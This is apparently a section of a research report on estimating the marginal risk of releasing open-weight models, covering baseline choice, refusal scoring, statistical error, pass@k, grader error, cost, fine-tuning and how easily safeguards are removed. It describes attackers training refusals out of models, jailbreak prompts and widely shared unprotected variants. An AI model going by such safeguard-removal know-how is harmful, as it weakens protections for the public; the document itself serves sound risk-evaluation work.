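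The argument's weakest point is that people can keep working on both sets of weights after the release. The bound holds only if this later work doesn't help the new model more than the comparison model. Suppose the new model scores 60 and the comparison model 58, and today's attackers could raise those scores to 62 and 64. The measured lead of 2 points is a safe upper bound, since the true lead is −2. A year later, better methods raise the best scores to 75 and 66. The true lead is now 9 points, which exceeds the developer's bound of 2.

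Wallace and colleagues acknowledge using simple scaffolds and small training sets, but this does not by itself invalidate the bound, because the comparison models had even less help. The bound fails only if further effort would improve gpt-oss more than it would improve the comparison models. That might happen in biology, because an attacker could restore the hazardous material that OpenAI filtered out of gpt-oss's training data, while a model trained without that filter would have no such gain to make. The comparison with o4-mini suggests that this gain would be small.

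Attackers will probably also shift their attention to a new release that leads its rivals, because people who modify open models tend to start with the best one available. That model will then attract most of the later work, while the developer's extra effort ends at release. If a model is clearly the strongest open one, its developer should expect the bound to weaken within months.

The argument does not apply to a closed comparison model with its safeguards switched off. OpenAI's biology tests used o3 this way, and CAISI ran closed models with the developers' outer safeguards disabled. The resulting score may be higher than most attackers could get, in which case the comparison model's gap is negative.

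Suppose a closed model scores 65 without safeguards, but attackers can get only 50 from the public version. A new open model scores 60 in testing, and attackers can get 62 from it. The measured difference is 60 − 65, or −5, so the release appears to add nothing. The true difference for attackers is 62 − 50, or +12. That gpt-oss scored below o3 therefore doesn't put an upper limit on what gpt-oss added for people who could not get past o3's safeguards.

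### Refusals as missing data

A model's refusal doesn't show whether it could have done the task. Statisticians would call the result missing, but many scoring systems record it as a failure. In SaferAI's comparison, Claude Opus 4.7's refusals left the cyber benchmark unfinished, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web. Recording Opus 4.7's refusals as failures would have put GLM-5.2 far ahead, although the same report describes Opus 4.7 as a few months more advanced.

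Suppose a comparison model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and solves 45 of the other 60. A new model refuses nothing and solves 70.

| Treatment of the 40 refusals | Comparison model's score | New model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 45% | +25 |
| Leave them out of the comparison model's score | 75% | −5 |
| Assume the model could have solved them all | 85% | −15 |

The developer can report any lead between −15 and +25 from the same answers, depending on how it treats refusals. Leaving out the refusals assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused tasks as on the rest. That's unlikely, because models refuse the tasks that look most dangerous, and those may be harder or easier than average. Comparing the models only on the 60 tasks that both attempted gives them the same questions but discards the tasks that matter most for risk.

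How to score a refusal depends on whether it would stop an attacker. A capable attacker can train refusals out of an open-weight model, so they should not lower its score. On a closed model, refusals are a real obstacle, though some attackers will get around them. The closed model's full capability is therefore too high a baseline for marginal risk, and its score with refusals counted as failures is probably too low. A developer can report both baselines and include the difference in the uncertainty.

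Refusals are a particular problem in biology because refusal rates vary so much between models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models on 542 expert-written questions, some hazardous and some harmless. The least cautious model refused under 10% of the hazardous questions, and the most cautious refused nearly all of them. Every open-weight model refused fewer than half. If an evaluator counted refusals of such questions as failures, the ranking would mostly reflect how cautious the models were.

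A closed model's behavior can also change from one month to the next. During the three months when SecureBio was finishing its study, refusals of hazardous questions by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% because Google had added a filter to its service. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused less often than before. A new open model tested against Gemini after the change could look stronger by comparison, even though neither model had become better at biology. Evaluators who use closed models for comparison therefore need to record the date of each run and rerun the closed models when they test a new model.

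Evaluators handle refusals in different ways, and each leaves a different gap between a model's measured and actual capability. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow cyber task but answered after a few repeat attempts. In the gpt-oss study, all the open models refused some questions on Gryphon Free Response. Wallace and colleagues trained the refusals out of gpt-oss, but used special prompts and repeated sampling to get answers from the others. Those workarounds can lower the quality of an answer. CAISI found that published prompts for getting past safeguards often made GLM-5.2's replies less detailed. For this reason alone, the gap on Gryphon Free Response may have been larger for the comparison models than for gpt-oss, which would exaggerate gpt-oss's relative score.

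### Equal effort or best effort

An evaluator can give every model the same treatment or try to get the best performance from each. CAISI mostly does the first. It runs agent tests in one standard scaffold and sets the budget in advance, such as one million weighted tokens on CTF-Archive or 300 messages per task on ExploitBench. Others can repeat the procedure, and the result doesn't depend on which model the evaluator knows best.

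Equal effort can still favor some models, because no scaffold suits every model equally. CAISI notes that its scores on the software test SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget. If the shortfall is about the same for every model, it cancels in a comparison. But CAISI did not treat the models identically in every respect. It ran GLM-5.2 with the settings Z.ai recommends, since unsuitable settings would lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability.

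A best-effort design comes closer to measuring marginal risk, because attackers will choose whatever set-up works best for the model they have. It also takes far more resources, which is why Wallace and colleagues did not attempt it. The result also depends on the evaluator's skill with each model, and nobody can be sure that no better method exists. As a minimum standard, Wei and colleagues propose that evaluators keep raising the number of attempts and the length of each run until the score stops rising, and publish the evidence that it has stopped. This limits the part of the gap caused by compute budgets, but not the part caused by fine-tuning or a better scaffold.

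| Design | What it estimates | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal effort | The difference under one shared set-up | The set-up suits one model better |
| Best effort on every model | The difference attackers would face | High cost, and uneven skill with each model |
| Best effort on the new model only | An upper bound on its lead over open models | The bound is too loose, or later work breaks it |

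A developer with a limited budget could reasonably start by putting its best effort into the new model only. On tests where the fine-tuned model does no better than an ordinary version of an existing open model, fine-tuning the existing model would probably not change the conclusion, so the developer can skip it. On tests where the new model clearly leads, the developer should put its remaining effort into the existing open model that does best on that test and measure how much of the lead remains.

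For gpt-oss, that would have meant giving at least one rival the same browser and biology training before running TroubleshootingBench again. OpenAI would have had much stronger evidence that the marginal risk was small if the lead had disappeared, and could have said with more confidence that the release added some risk if the lead had remained. Training one rival would have taken far fewer resources than fine-tuning all three, though the best open rival at the time may have needed different training software from OpenAI's own.

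An equal-effort run is still worth adding because it takes few resources and outsiders can check it. If the new model leads by 2 points under equal effort and by 12 when it alone gets extra training, most of the 12 points probably reflect the developer's work on it. If the new model leads by 12 points in both runs, the extra training explains little of the lead, and the developer should take that lead seriously unless the shared set-up suits the new model.

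## Random noise in scores and in differences between scores

Two equally capable models, tested with equal effort, will usually get different scores. A test contains only some of the questions an evaluator could have asked, and a model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Graders make mistakes, and so do the human experts whose scores serve as a baseline. Statisticians have good methods for most of these errors, so a developer can work out before running a test how small a difference the test could detect.

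### Questions and attempts

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. A model's result on a question then depends on how hard that question is for the model and on the luck of the attempt:

variance of a score = (variance between questions + variance between attempts ÷ attempts per question) ÷ number of questions

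If the model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, two attempts per question reduce the total variance by a third compared with one attempt, and four reduce it by half. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from using a limited set of questions.

Evaluators can also make a model's answers less random by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how often the model departs from its most likely output. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. Lowering the temperature changes the behaviour under test, and in one of his examples it triples the variance between questions.

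Whether the random selection of questions matters depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. The US standards agency NIST addresses this in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An estimate of marginal risk needs generalized accuracy, because attackers will face problems that are not in the test.

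### The error of a score and of a difference

If a model gets a share p of n questions right, with one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. A hypothetical model that scored 40% on the 101-question virology test in the gpt-oss study would have a standard error of 4.9 points, so the interval would be 40% ± 9.6 points.

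The difference between two models contains the errors of both. If they answered different questions, or if the evaluator has only their overall scores, the comparison is unpaired:

standard error of an unpaired difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

For two models near 40%, the margin is ±13.5 points. The evaluator can do better if both models answered the same questions and the individual results are available. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so some of the luck cancels:

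standard error of a paired difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results across questions. With r = 0.5, the margin is ±9.6 points, the same as for one model's score.

Assuming a correlation of 0.5 may be optimistic when each model gets only one attempt per question. Suppose the two models' underlying chances of success have a correlation of 0.5 across questions and are each spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The correlation between their single-attempt results would be about 0.17, because chance affects each attempt independently. The margin would then be about ±12.3 points. Averaging several attempts per question brings the correlation closer to 0.5.

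Pairing takes no extra testing when a developer runs all the models itself, but a developer that copies a rival's score from a published table usually can't do it.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a gap. Power is the chance that a test will find a true gap of a given size statistically significant. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level:

questions needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference per question ÷ gap²

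If both models score near 40% and r = 0.5, the variance of the difference per question is 0.24. Detecting a 4-point gap therefore takes about 1,200 questions (7.85 × 0.24 ÷ 0.04²).

| True gap | Questions needed, paired (r = 0.5) | Questions needed per model, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 18,800 | 37,700 |
| 3 points | 2,100 | 4,200 |
| 4 points | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 5 points | 750 | 1,500 |
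| 10 points | 190 | 380 |

With 101 paired questions, the smallest gap the evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting is nearly 14 points. A true gap of 4 points would be statistically significant only about 13% of the time, and one of 10 points slightly more than half the time. Finding no significant difference on a test of this size is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally capable.

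### The gaps reported for gpt-oss

Most of the gaps Wallace and colleagues reported are smaller than a test of about 100 questions can detect. Under the assumptions in the table, confirming the fine-tuned model's 1-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge would take nearly 19,000 questions. Confirming its 3-point deficit against o3 on professional CTF challenges would take about 2,100, or fewer with repeated attempts.

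The lead of 3 to 5 points over DeepSeek R1-0528 is an average over SecureBio's four tests, so it is more precise than the result on any one test. Three of the tests had 200, 101 and 70 questions. If the fourth, HPCT, had 100, as in the version Reflection later used, the margin of error on the average lead would be about ±4.8 points, assuming paired results and r = 0.5. A measured lead of 4 points would then be compatible with a true lead from about −1 to 9. The real margin is probably slightly smaller because the 70-question test gives partial credit. But the calculation treats the four tests as the only ones that matter, so it leaves out variation between tests.

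TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss had a significant lead over all three open models, had only 52 questions. With one attempt per question and r = 0.5, a lead would have to exceed 13 points to be significant. Many attempts per question could lower that threshold to about 8 points if difficulty were spread evenly, as in Miller's example.

The lead was therefore probably large, unless the intervals were too narrow. Wallace and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results and measuring how much the score varies. They do not specify whether they redrew questions, attempts or both for the biology tests. If they redrew only attempts, the lead could be significant on those 52 questions but not for protocols in general.

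### Small counts

The usual standard error formula fails when a model succeeds almost never or almost always. A model with no successes gets a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that it could never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using the formula on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

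They recommend the Wilson interval, which adjusts for small samples, or a Bayesian interval, which combines the results with a stated starting assumption about the model's ability. For a score of 40% on 101 questions, the Wilson interval (31.0% to 49.8%) is nearly the same as the ordinary one (30.4% to 49.6%).

The choice matters much more for results like Kimi K3's, which achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks and completed one of ten attacks on the cyber range. If its true success rate on such tasks were q, the chance of failing all 41 would be (1 − q)^41, which falls to 5% when q is about 7%. Zero out of 41 is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, at a one-sided 95% limit. An attacker with a 7% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about half the time.

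For one success in ten, the methods give these 95% intervals:

| Method | Interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary formula | −9% to 29% |
| Wilson | 2% to 40% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 2% to 41% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.3% to 45% |

For one success in ten runs, the ordinary formula for a confidence interval includes impossible negative rates. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, so it is often wider than necessary, but a cautious developer might prefer it when the outcome is severe. With this result, ten runs can't distinguish an attack that almost never works from one that works nearly half the time. One of the leading closed models succeeded in six of ten runs, and even that difference just misses significance on Fisher's exact test (p = 0.06), a standard method for small counts. The average number of steps completed uses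 more of the information in each run, so it separates the models better.

All these calculations assume that the results are independent, which is doubtful for the 41 tasks. UK AISI and CAISI explain that every task uses a flaw in Chrome's V8 engine. If Kimi K3 lacks one technique that most V8 exploits need, it will fail most of the tasks. If the 41 tasks hold only as much information as ten independent ones, the upper limit rises from 7% to 26%. The ten runs on the range are closer to independent, but they all attack the same network, so their interval doesn't include how much the model's success rate would vary on other networks.

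### Estimating pass@k

An evaluator could measure pass@12 by making 12 attempts at each task and recording whether any succeeded. The result would depend heavily on luck, so evaluators often make more attempts than they need. They then calculate what share of all possible sets of k attempts contains at least one success. With n attempts and c successes on a task:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

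C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those k-attempt sets that contain only failures, and the evaluator averages the result over all tasks. If attempts at a task are independent and have the same chance of success, this estimate is right on average. Putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − rate)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average.

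The estimate can still be very noisy. If an evaluator estimates pass@12 from 16 attempts at a task, the estimate is 0% with no successes. A single lucky success on a hard task raises it to 75%, and a second raises it to 95%. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, warn that rankings based on pass@k are often unstable when there are few attempts. They propose estimating each model's underlying success rate instead, with an interval around it.

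The proposal makes sense for ranking models, but a risk assessment still needs pass@k when attackers can retry. The developer can first estimate the success rate on each task, then calculate pass@k from it, including the uncertainty in that rate. Making many more than k attempts at each task also reduces the noise in the estimate.

### The cybersecurity intervals in the gpt-oss study

Wallace and colleagues label the intervals on their cybersecurity scores as 95%, but according to a footnote, they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the resampled scores, which covers only 90%. If the errors are roughly normal, the intervals are about 16% narrower than true 95% intervals.

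A larger problem is that the team resampled the attempts at each challenge but kept the set of challenges fixed. The intervals therefore describe what NIST calls benchmark accuracy. They are suitable for judging whether gpt-oss would score similarly if someone reran the same challenges, but too narrow for judging how it would do on other challenges of the same kind.

In Miller's evenly spread example, differences between questions account for six-sevenths of the variance when 12 attempts are averaged for each question. An interval that left them out would be only 38% as wide as it should be, or about a third as wide if it also used the wrong percentiles. The exact shortfall for gpt-oss would differ because its scores are pass@12 rather than averages.

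The footnote also warns that the method can produce skewed intervals. Suppose the team made 12 attempts at each challenge. If only one attempt at a challenge succeeded, a new sample of 12, drawn with replacement, would miss that success 35% of the time, and the challenge would then count as unsolved. A challenge with no successes would stay unsolved in every sample. Resampling can therefore lower the score but never raise it, so the measured score is at the top of its interval.

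Correcting the intervals would not overturn the finding that fine-tuning made no clear difference in cybersecurity, since the gain was already within the narrower intervals. But with wider intervals, the true benefit of fine-tuning could be larger than the scores suggest, and the 3-point deficit against o3 would be less certain.

### The estimate of 367 attempts

To estimate how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to its scores:

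pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. The attempts are independent if α is 1, and each further attempt adds less if α is lower. The curve reaches 75% at 367 attempts, which the team calls a naive estimate.

The study does not report p or α. As an illustration, p = 20% and α = 0.309 would give about the same answer, and small changes in α would alter it greatly:

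| α, with p = 20% | pass@12 | Attempts needed to reach 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 36% | About 680 |
| 0.309 | 38% | About 370 |
| 0.34 | 41% | About 215 |

An evaluator with intervals several points wide could not tell these curves apart at 12 attempts, but their predictions for 75% differ by a factor of three. The reason is that reaching 75% requires:

k = (ln 0.25 ÷ ln(1 − p))^(1 ÷ α)

When α is around 0.3, any error in the part inside the brackets is raised to a power of more than 3.

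The curve also assumes that gpt-oss would eventually solve every challenge, because it always approaches 100%. If gpt-oss could never solve 30% of the challenges, it would not reach 75% with any number of attempts. An attacker who learned from each failure might need far fewer than 367 attempts.

In a figure caption, Wallace and colleagues write that reaching 50%, their figure for professional human performance, would take hundreds of attempts. This doesn't match the fitted curve well. For any α up to 1, reaching 75% on the curve takes at least twice as many attempts as reaching 50%, so if 75% takes 367 attempts, 50% would take at most about 184. It is reasonable to conclude that gpt-oss would need many more than 12 attempts at hard challenges to reach 75%, but a risk calculation should not treat 367 as a measured value.

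### Grader error

CTF tasks and multiple-choice questions are easy to grade automatically, but written answers require judgement, which evaluators often leave to another language model. In their gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade ProtocolQA and an LLM to grade Gryphon Free Response against detailed rubrics. They give no error rate for either grader.

When answers are simply right or wrong, the effect of grader error is:

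measured score = true score × (1 − share of right answers rejected) + (1 − true score) × share of wrong answers accepted

If a grader marks 10% of correct answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers correct, models with true scores of 40% and 45% will receive scores of 42% and 46%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4, and the evaluator needs at least 50% more questions to detect it. Grading errors that occur at the same rate for both models therefore make a new release look closer to existing models than it is.

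Grading errors that favour one model can create a gap where none exists. Suppose two models each answer 40% of questions correctly, and the grader rejects 10% of each model's correct answers. If it also accepts 15% of one model's wrong answers because they are long and confident, but only 10% of the other's, the measured scores will be 45% and 42%.

*LLM judges on trial*, from the AI Security Institute, presents a statistical framework for checking the reliability of automated graders. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against calculating error bars directly from raw LLM grades, as many evaluators do. To measure the LLM grader's error rate, a developer can have experts regrade a random sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them. Measuring a 10% error rate to within 4 percentage points takes about 220 answers, and the developer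 has to measure the rate separately for right and wrong answers.

### Small human baselines

Human baselines usually come from far fewer results than model scores do. The expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench is the 80th percentile of 12 people's scores. That percentile falls between the third- and fourth-best scores, so replacing one or two experts could noticeably change the threshold.

Even if the 12 experts were a random sample of all such experts and their scores measured skill perfectly, there would be a 7% chance (0.8^12) that all of them fell below the true 80th percentile. The range from the sixth-best score to the best would contain the true value about 91% of the time. Twelve ranked scores alone cannot give a 95% interval with an equal chance of error on each side, because its upper end would have to be above the best score.

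Luck also raises the high percentiles of expert scores. Suppose each of the 12 experts had a 30% chance of answering each of the 52 questions correctly. Some would score higher than others by luck, and the 80th-percentile score would typically be about 35%. A model that scored 33% would appear to fall short of a strong expert, although its score exceeded the true ability of every expert.

This error does not affect a comparison between two models, because the comparison doesn't use the experts' scores. It matters when a developer uses the baseline to argue that a model's absolute capability is low.

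### Questions that come in groups

Test questions often come in groups, such as several about the same laboratory protocol. A model that understands the protocol will tend to get all of them right, so each extra question about it adds less information than a question about a new protocol would. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make the standard error far too small. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was 0.44 points by the ordinary formula and 1.34 points after he allowed for the groups.

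When all groups are the same size, the correction is simple:

effective number of questions = number of questions ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups)

OpenAI wrote three questions for each of the 52 protocols in TroubleshootingBench but tested the models on only one from each. This avoided correlation between questions from the same protocol, with a modest loss of precision. If scores on such questions had a correlation of 0.3, all 156 would have given about as much precision as 98 independent questions, compared with the 52 used.

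Repeated attempts at the same task also form a group. Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, presumably ten at each of the 41 tasks. Treating the attempts as independent gives a success rate of 12% ± 3 points, but a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task would widen the margin to more than ±7 points. Mythos Preview produced 56 exploits in 410 attempts, or 14%, which is well within the margin of error of GLM-5.3's result.

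Miller's grouped formula works well only when there are many groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its intervals were too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave the right coverage at every test size. That model had an advantage because they generated the data from its assumptions. But when they changed those assumptions, the Bayesian methods still generally did at least as well as the ordinary formulas.

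### Many comparisons

An evaluator who compares enough pairs of models will eventually find a significant difference by chance. The gpt-oss study had four in-house biology tests and three open comparison models, which makes 12 comparisons. If all the models were equally capable and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level. The chance of at least one in favour of gpt-oss would be 26%.

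These comparisons are not independent, because each test compares the same gpt-oss score with three rivals' scores. The TroubleshootingBench result is therefore weaker evidence than three independent wins would be. If gpt-oss scored high by chance on those 52 questions, that would have improved its result against all three rivals.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. On TroubleshootingBench, the lead needed for significance would rise from about 13 to about 19 points. This protects against false alarms but makes a real increase in capability easier to miss, so a developer that wants to show its model adds nothing has an incentive to correct heavily. A fairer approach is to choose the comparisons in advance, report the uncorrected interval for each, and state how many there were.

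Comparing a new model with the highest-scoring of several rivals tends to understate the new model's marginal risk, because the highest score is usually due partly to luck. Suppose three rivals and a new model all have true scores of 40% on a test of 101 questions, with r = 0.5. On average, the highest-scoring rival will appear about 3 points better than the new model. With 12 rivals, as in Reflection's assessment of Beam, the gap will be between 5 and 6 points. To avoid this bias, the developer can choose the strongest rival using one set of questions and measure the difference on another.

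### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model analyses all the tests, questions and attempts together. It estimates how much results vary at each level, then uses the results on every test to improve the estimate for each one. This is called partial pooling. In a simple case:

pooled lead on a test = average lead + weight × (measured lead on that test − average lead)

weight = between-test spread² ÷ (between-test spread² + standard error²)

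Suppose a model leads by 15 points on one small test, with a standard error of 7, but by 3 points on average across tests. If the true lead varies between tests by about 5 points, the pooled estimate of the lead on that test is 7 points. If it varies by 13.5 points, as in CAISI's general comparison of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the pooled estimate is more than 12 points.

UK AISI has released software for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends it particularly for tests with fewer than 20 results, and also uses it to average across fields with unequal numbers of questions. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all the questions is about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The paper's statistical model instead estimates overall performance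 at about 65%, midway between the two fields.

NIST recommends a similar method and illustrates it with 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method usually gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging when its assumptions hold. It can also separate variation in answers to the same question from variation between questions, so an evaluator can see whether more attempts or more questions would help most.

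There is some evidence that these methods also help on agent tests. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the HiBayES software, compares four methods on question-and-answer and agent benchmarks. Methods that ignored the grouping of results could produce false differences between models. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups.

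Partial pooling shrinks unusual results towards the average, which is useful when a result is a fluke but understates the marginal risk when a model really does have one dangerous strength. With only four tests, the pooled result will also depend heavily on the between-test spread that the evaluator assumes. A developer should therefore report the unpooled result next to the pooled one, especially for a test that measures a skill attackers are known to lack.

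Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule is unsafe for a release decision because collecting less data on one model makes it easier to satisfy. Suppose one model gets 4 of 10 questions right and another gets 550 of 1,000. The Bayesian interval runs from about 17% to 69% for the first model and from about 52% to 58% for the second. Under the rule, the models are equivalent, although their measured scores are 15 points apart and the first model was tested on only 10 questions. A claim of equivalence therefore needs an equivalence margin, the largest difference that the developer has agreed in advance to treat as negligible.

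## Cost, reliability, timing and other factors that scores leave out

Two models with the same test score can add very different amounts of risk, because expected harm also depends on how many attempts people make and how much damage each successful attempt does. Wallace and colleagues noted that their scores left out how easy a model is to fine-tune and run, as well as made-up answers, but they did not measure the effect of any of these factors.

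In a hypothetical example, attackers make 100 attempts a year with existing models, 2% succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage, so expected harm is $10 million a year. A developer then releases a model with the same scores as the existing ones.

| How the new model differs | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Marginal risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 100 | 2% | $5 million | $0 |
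| Much cheaper to run | 300 | 2% | $5 million | +$20 million |
| Fewer confident errors | 100 | 3% | $5 million | +$5 million |
| More useful to defenders | 100 | 1.5% | $4 million | −$4 million |

A developer who looked only at scores would report no marginal risk in all four cases.

### Cost per attempt

The best figures on cost come from AISI's comparison of open and closed models in July 2026. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, about 2.5 times less. The two models in each pair perform alike on AISI's narrow tasks, so their scores don't show that the cost gap is much larger in one pair than in the other.

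For an attacker who can keep trying, the price of a success matters more than the price of an attempt:

average cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

An attempt that costs 45 times less can be 45 times less likely to succeed and still have the same expected cost per success. This only helps on tasks the cheaper model can sometimes do. AISI's per-task costs cover tasks that both models always solved, so they can't be used to estimate the cost of success on harder ones. On the cyber range, where V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older, nearly all of its cheaper runs may fail.

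The prices are uncertain. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, and it warns that the real computing costs may differ. An attacker who wants privacy may also have to pay more. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a company hosting a model knows which model it is running, so the developer could arrange for that company to do some monitoring. Attackers can avoid this by running their own copy, but then they pay for hardware instead of the advertised price.

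Cheaper attempts raise the risk most when money limits the attacker. Suppose someone has $125 to spend on searching a copy of a program for flaws, and each attempt has a 1% chance of finding one. At Opus 4.5's price they can afford ten attempts, which gives a 10% chance of at least one success. At V4-Pro's price they can afford about 450, which gives a 99% chance if the attempts are independent.

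On a live system, an attempt can also set off an alarm. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 9% chance of detection that ends the attack, ten attempts give a 6.5% chance of success and 450 give 10%. More spending can't raise the chance of success above 10%, because the attacker is nine times as likely to be caught as to succeed on each attempt. Attackers who don't care which organisation they break into can move on to another target, so a low price still matters for indiscriminate crime.

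In biology, the model is usually a small part of the cost of an attempt. If a laboratory attempt costs $50,000, including $500 for the model (invented figures), a model that is 45 times cheaper saves less than 1% of the total. Materials, skill and weeks of work limit the number of attempts far more. Steph Guerra of RAND also points to motivational barriers along the whole pathway, which a lower price does little to reduce. Cheap computing could still help with steps that are repeatable on a computer, such as checking a design.

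### Hardware and fine-tuning

A model can add risk only through people who can run it. The gpt-oss model that OpenAI tested fits on one 80 GB chip. At $2 an hour, renting such a chip continuously for a month costs about $1,440, while a model that needs 16 of them costs about $23,000. Tse and colleagues argue that the computing power and expertise needed for the largest open models concentrate the risk among well-resourced attackers.

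The gpt-oss model is half the size of Qwen3 Thinking, which has 235 billion weights according to Epoch AI. Where their scores differed by no more than noise, gpt-oss could still have brought the same ability to people who could not easily run Qwen3 Thinking. Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how many such people there are. The number is probably small among attackers with a seven-figure budget, since they could run either model, but it could be larger among hobbyists and petty criminals.

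The hardware barrier doesn't last long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. A very large model may therefore add little risk among ordinary users at release but contribute to much more once other developers produce small models of the same ability. Wallace and colleagues also expect that small open models could eventually reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

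Ease of fine-tuning works differently because only one person has to do it. Tse and colleagues divide potential users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the developer's. They stress that a more skilled group can publish a modified version for everyone with less skill. Even if only 20 groups in the world can fine-tune a model, the difficulty offers little protection once one of them shares the result. It offers more if those groups want to keep their work secret, as a state programme or a criminal business might.

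A developer doing malicious fine-tuning could, with little extra effort, record how much data, computing and staff time each gain in score took. These records matter because a model that reaches 60% after an afternoon of fine-tuning is more worrying than one that takes a specialist team a month to get there.

### How long safeguards last

Removing an open model's safeguards seems to be easy in most cases. Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", and within reach of many capable actors. She gave this result in a 2026 interview without naming the models, the method or the price, so it is hard to use in a numerical estimate. The number of modified models online also suggests that removal is easy. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that searching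 Hugging Face for the usual term for models with their refusals removed returns more than 8,000 results. Many are probably variants of the same few models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss alone.

If safeguards are equally easy to remove from every open model, the developer can compare open models without them. Safeguards matter to the comparison when the new model's are unusually durable or weak. Even durable safeguards mostly delay misuse, because once one person publishes an unprotected version, everyone else can use it.

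Tse and colleagues consider filtering hazardous material out of the original training data one of the most durable defences. Filtering aims to stop a model from acquiring a capability, whereas later training can suppress a capability that the model still has. In the studies they review, filtered models resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models that developers had tried to make safe afterwards, with no loss on unrelated tasks. But a filtered model can still use hazardous information that a person or a search tool supplies. The benefit also depends on the quality of the filter. Comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini gave no clear sign that filtering had lowered gpt-oss's biology scores.

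Tests of durability are unreliable. Tse and colleagues warn that they can make safeguards look stronger than they are, and conclude that estimates of the remaining risk should be treated as more uncertain for an open model than for one behind a monitored service. They also report that the gap in dangerous capability between protected and unprotected models grows with model size. A developer who tests only the protected version will therefore tend to make larger errors as its models get larger.

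### Confident errors

Many tests give no credit for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". But someone relying on the answer can look elsewhere if the response is "I don't know", whereas they may spend weeks acting on a plausible wrong answer.

Suppose two models each give correct advice 60% of the time. The first responds "I don't know" in 30% of cases and gives wrong advice in 10%, while the second gives confident but wrong advice in the other 40%. A novice needs correct advice at five separate steps, cannot recognise a mistake, and has a 50% chance of finding the answer elsewhere when the model responds "I don't know". With the first model, the novice has a 75% chance of getting each step right and a 24% chance of getting all five right. With the second, the chance of getting all five right is 8%, even though the models have the same score.

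The Active Site trial suggests that a model's reliability matters in practice, since wrong advice from the models seems to have caused many of the failures at DNA assembly. Experts are better at catching such mistakes, so reliability makes less difference to them. It also matters less in cybersecurity, where an attacker can often run a program and find out within seconds whether the model was right. A false claim about a live target is a bigger problem because testing it may alert the defenders.

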